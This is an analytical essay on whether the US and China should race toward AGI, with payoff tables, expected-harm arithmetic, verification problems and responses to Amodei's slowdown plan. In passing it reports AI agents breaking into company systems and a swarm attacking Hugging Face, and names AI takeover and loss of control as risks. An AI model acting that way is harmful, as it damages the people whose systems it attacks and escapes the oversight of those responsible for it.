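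Race rhetoric has not always risen and fallen with rivalry. Trump uses stronger race language than Biden did, yet his government let Nvidia sell China some chips that Biden's rules had blocked. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that America has not consistently behaved like a racer. Werbach's explanation is that someone who expects a final winner may be happy to sell to the loser in the meantime, because the sales spread American technology. Since rhetoric and policy can move in different directions, rhetoric could have effects of its own.

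### Fear of the technology as common ground

Alarm about the rival may make cooperation harder, while alarm about the technology may make it easier. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading experts in the US and China and found some in each country who worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. Chinese experts can agree with an American warning about these dangers, but not with a warning about China.

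Chinese readers can be receptive to a warning about AI even when its author also warns about the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* does both. The day after he published it, AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, summarized it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). That response doesn't show what the government thinks, however, and in September Beijing dismissed American warnings about human extinction as fearmongering.

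Fear of nuclear weapons helped change the minds of both signers of the INF Treaty. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Gorbachev later said the 1986 Chernobyl accident had opened his eyes to what a nuclear war would mean. Similarly, the agreements of autumn 2026 came after AI agents broke into real companies' systems that summer and prominent people called for stricter rules in September. The timing suggests that alarm about the technology helped bring the two governments together despite the race rhetoric, though Trump and Xi also wanted to settle trade disputes and had several reasons to look cooperative.

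Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees a practical benefit in such contact because each country can learn which precautions the other takes. This can reassure a government whose rival turns out to be careful, but a government that finds its rival reckless may decide it had better build AGI first.

The strongest evidence that race rhetoric makes cooperation harder comes from Washington, where advocates of caution have lost influence and politicians have publicly cited China when rejecting or postponing safety measures. The Cold War provides decent evidence that a rival can take hostile words as a sign of intent, but there is still little evidence that Beijing has done so. Researchers in the two countries remain in contact, although their discussions seldom reach policymakers. China's companies are moving quickly for their own reasons, and its government hasn't visibly started a race to AGI in response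 to American speeches. If American leaders stopped talking about a race, the first effect would probably be that politicians in Washington would find it harder to dismiss a safety rule by mentioning China.

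## Choosing between racing and agreement

The last premise in the case for racing is that racing lowers the total danger. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that a country can finish a race with more power over its rival than before and still be worse off than if it had done something else. So it isn't enough to show that racing would put America further ahead of China; racing also has to be safer than the alternatives, including an agreement.

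### Three versions of the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view of the world and then change it twice. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Racers' view | After counting the dangers of a mutual race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
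| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

As before, only the order of the numbers matters. In the racers' view, racing dominates, meaning it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because they think AGI brings several largely separate dangers. These include a takeover by AI, misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that could make institutions collapse, and the possibility that people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had lost control. Better alignment research would help most against a takeover. The other dangers also need laws, treaties and changes in how people behave, none of which a government can speed up much. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because finding out that a system is dangerous doesn't help a developer that can't risk stopping.

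Racing still dominates after this change (4 against 3, and 1 against 0). Both countries would gain more from an agreement than before, but neither has any more reason to hold back alone.

The other change, lowering the lone racer's payoff to 3, does stop racing from always being the better choice, because neither side now gains by breaking a joint pause. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government might race anyway.

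The case against racing may be stronger than these numbers show. A country that races alone also has less time for safety tests, which should push its payoff below 3. And if AGI doesn't bring a decisive advantage, holding back alone should score above 0. If it scored 2, more than a mutual race, holding back would never be the worse choice. The argument for racing depends mostly on scoring it 0, which assumes that coming second would be a catastrophe.

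*China won't win the AI race* suggests that doubts about a decisive advantage may not calm people. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains may see even more reason to race, and would leave the lone racer's payoff at 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would call this ordinary competition, but the label matters less than whether a country can recover from losing, and it can recover from a gradual loss.

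They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Racing might then be justified, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's domination. If extinction were much worse, and a mutual race made it likely enough, the payoff from that race would fall below 0, and a country would do better to let a determined rival win.

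### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt

With a mutual race as the worst outcome, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, explain chicken with the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to give up loses. Losing is humiliating, but it is better than going over the edge. (In the film, one of them tries to jump out too late and catches his sleeve on the door handle.)

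They contrast this with the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so a hunter has reason to leave only if the others seem likely to leave.

Two comparisons determine which game a country is in. In the table, "coming second" means holding back while the rival races.

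| Game | Winning alone compared with joint restraint | Coming second compared with a mutual race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Better | Worse | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Chicken | Better | Better | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Stag hunt | Worse | Worse | Do the same as the rival |
| No dilemma | Worse | Better | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Someone who thinks coming second is the worst outcome could be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether they would rather win alone than have both sides hold back. If they think a lone winner would probably lose control of its own AGI, they should be happy to hold back if they trust the rival to do the same.

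Babic and Wong think AI is most like a stag hunt. A race needs a prize that only one side can have, they argue, but many countries can use the same model at once, as they already do with DeepSeek's open models. Countries can share models but not world domination, so this won't persuade anyone who expects AI to give one side a decisive advantage. The argument works better for trade and for avoiding mistakes such as overestimating a threat, which Babic and Wong also count among the gains from cooperation.

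A country's best strategy also depends on the game. In chicken, a country gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so a slogan like "whoever wins AI wins" could be a useful bluff. In a stag hunt, the same slogan would frighten away a partner who was willing to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each side would rather cheat even if it were sure the other wouldn't. The two governments may not be in the same game, and neither can see the other's payoffs.

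### How bad losing would have to be

Rankings don't show how likely each outcome is. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the calculation treats a rival's domination and a fatal accident as mutually exclusive.

| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival dominates | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a fatal accident | 5% | 15% |

Let the harm from the accident be 1 and the harm from domination be d. The expected harm is 0.30d + 0.05 without racing and 0.10d + 0.15 with it. Racing has the lower expected harm if d is greater than 0.5, meaning domination is more than half as bad as the accident. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be 20% as bad as extinction should hold back, and someone who thinks it would be 80% as bad should race.

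The answer changes if China responds by speeding up too. If racing then cuts the chance of Chinese domination only to 20%, it is safer only if domination would be worse than extinction. There may also be a better alternative to racing than doing nothing. Suppose an agreement would reduce the chance of domination to 15% and keep the chance of an accident at 5%. Racing would then be safer than the agreement only if domination were more than twice as bad as extinction.

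In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the blogger niplav (2024) made a more elaborate version of this calculation with a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain inputs at random many times and averages the results. To niplav's surprise, racing did better on average than not racing. In the model, campaigning for an international AI project instead was worthwhile if the campaign had at least a 20% chance of success.

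The inputs explain much of this result. In the model, the chance of an AI catastrophe averages 10% if America wins a race, 20% if China wins a race, and 15% if America holds back and China gets there first. Racing therefore makes a catastrophe less likely whenever America has a better than even chance of winning. In that case, racing reduces both harms, so there is hardly any trade-off.

Commenters objected that the model left out the rival's response. One read it as assuming that China was certain to build the technology first if America didn't race. Another pointed out that the two countries' timelines should move together, since they work on similar problems with similar methods, and niplav agreed that modeling them this way would be better.

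niplav had also chosen the probabilities to suit a typical reader. niplav's own estimates were about 60% for a catastrophe, mostly in scenarios with a race, and about 45% without one. If 60% is the figure for a race that America is sure to win, people survive in 40% of cases with racing and 55% without. Racing is then better only for someone who thinks a surviving world led by China would be worth less than 73% (0.40/0.55) of one led by America. Many Americans would probably say that it would be, so even a pessimist about accidents could favour racing if there were no third option.

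### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Their co-authors include Dung and two people from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for superintelligence to be prohibited until it is safe.

In their model each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. A state that pauses avoids this risk but becomes less likely to win. It can still win, so "pausing" is closer to working slowly with every precaution than to stopping. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.

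The chance of winning depends on who is ahead and on σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q / 0.15 − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, C has to be at least 1.6. A state will pause even though its rival is racing only if C is at least 8.9.

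These thresholds are easier to interpret as a comparison between losing and the catastrophe. Measured from a safe win, losing costs W and the catastrophe costs 1 + C. The formulas then give the following limits on how bad losing can be, as a share of the catastrophe, before a state prefers to race:

| State | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.1 | 39% | 10% |
| Equal rivals, σ = 0.2 | 57% | 32% |
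| Leader with a 73% chance of winning, σ = 0.1 | 72% | 19% |
| Laggard with a 27% chance of winning, σ = 0.1 | 26% | 7% |

With σ at 0.1, two equal states that both think losing would be 20% as bad as the catastrophe are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. If they think losing would be 80% as bad, both will race, and if they think it would be 1% as bad, both will pause without any agreement. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, much as a less decisive race did in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

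The laggard is harder to persuade than the leader, because it has more to gain from racing while the other side pauses. If the leader is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time on equal terms, it can pause while the laggard races and still win 82% of the time. A country that wants a mutual pause may therefore find it easier to reach one with a rival that is level with it. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, similarly argues that if America and China are neck and neck, "they should race less rather than more".

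Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the danger, that each state knows what the other is doing, and that the race ends when someone wins. But the loser could still build an unsafe system later, so a pause by the eventual winner would remove less of the danger than it does in their model.

They accept that competition still dominates but think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, which would bring a moratorium closer. Part of their evidence is Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The incidents of summer 2026, which happened after the paper came out, are better evidence for their view.

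### What an agreement would need

A state willing to pause if its rival does needs a way to check that the rival has paused. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI agreement would need verification. Governments could count chips, inspect data centres and place observers inside companies. None of these methods would reliably find a small hidden project, and observers might learn secrets useful to their own country's developers.

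An agreement can deter cheating without perfect verification. Suppose, for this example, that the payoffs in the racers' view are real amounts. A country that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices. If the other side notices in time, it starts racing again and both get 2. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worse on average than complying if the chance of getting caught in time is above 50%. If a mutual race is worth only 1, a chance above one in three is enough. Governments that fear a race more can therefore accept weaker inspections.

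In this example the penalty for cheating is that the race resumes, which also hurts the country that kept its word. A government might hesitate to impose it, so an agreement would work better with other penalties. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want America to be ready to threaten to throttle trade, though mainly to bring China into a mutual deal rather than to enforce one. Sabotage, the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction, would be a harsher and more dangerous penalty.

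Delays in detecting cheating would hurt the country that is behind more. Suppose China is seven months behind America, and inspectors take three months to notice a secret project that works at full speed while the other side stands still. Cheating by China would still leave America four months ahead, while cheating by America would extend its lead to ten months. China therefore has good reason to demand close inspection of American laboratories, which may be the hardest demand for an American president to accept.

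Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it in second place permanently. A 1922 treaty between the world's naval powers partly supports them. It allowed Japan only three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this for more than a decade, but it resented the terms and announced in 1934 that it would leave. An AI agreement might do some good even if it lasted only a few years. But a navy that leaves a treaty needs years to build new battleships, whereas an AI developer could start a larger training run as soon as it had the chips.

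Without an agreement, the leader can gain extra time for safety only by giving up some or all of its lead. If China kept up its pace, America could use a seven-month lead to stop for seven months, or to work at half speed for 14, before China caught up.

Many precautions require giving up far less than that. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, America had about ten times as much computing power as China in November 2025. If all American developers had to add monitoring like OpenAI's, which took about 20% more computing power, America's advantage would fall from ten times to a little over eight.

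### Amodei's plan and the replies

The proposal that has drawn the most attention is the one Amodei made in September 2026. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company lets in independent evaluators, as Anthropic has already done.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can progress without checks. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so governments would have to help.
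3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators could also help with the later steps, since people who watch the training itself can tell whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently. Studying the dangers then would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in the models of 2026, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. One reason for the urgency is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet within six to 12 months.

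In November Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The following month he said he would support a pause if it was global, included China and could be verified by others, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. That lead is about seven months, so slowing down without China would gain only months. To gain the extra year or two, America would need either China's agreement or the much longer lead that Anthropic wants export controls to produce. Chinese critics have noticed that Amodei's plan pursues both at once.

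*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America wants "technological hegemony in AI". The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei asks Washington to hold China back by restricting chips, computing power and models, while admitting that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" (*China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

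Xiang has a point, since a Chinese official would see little benefit in a slowdown that began by making China's position worse. But America could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. Amodei isn't proposing this, since in his November essay he supports both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

Trump made the opposite accusation, calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt. Less than two weeks later, Washington and Beijing still agreed to hold regular talks on AI.

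Leavy (2026) gives reasons for Trump's view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks a country can win either by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan endangers both. Amodei wants an owner to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible with open weights. China already leads in open models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

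Leavy is right that rules of this kind would limit which open models American companies could publish. The result would be lost influence and markets, which is much less serious than Chinese domination. The worry about superintelligence does not account for Amodei's condition that America slow down by no more than its lead. A better objection is that nobody knows how long the lead is. Recent estimates range from two months to nine, and a government that slowed down by nine months when its lead was only two would fall seven months behind.

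Mowshowitz thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports tighter chip controls. Karpf asks why AI companies should set the pace, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. Limits on the whole industry would also restrain the companies trying to overtake Anthropic. That is a good reason for governments to write the limits, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

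Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He also says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes China's AI would stay obedient. This criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control too.

Bauschard's more troubling objection is that if America gained the lead Amodei wants, long enough to slow down safely, China could decide that this was its last chance to act, perhaps against Taiwan or American AI projects. America could try to reassure China by promising to spend the lead on safety, but China would have little reason to believe this unless its own inspectors, or others it trusted, could see inside American laboratories.
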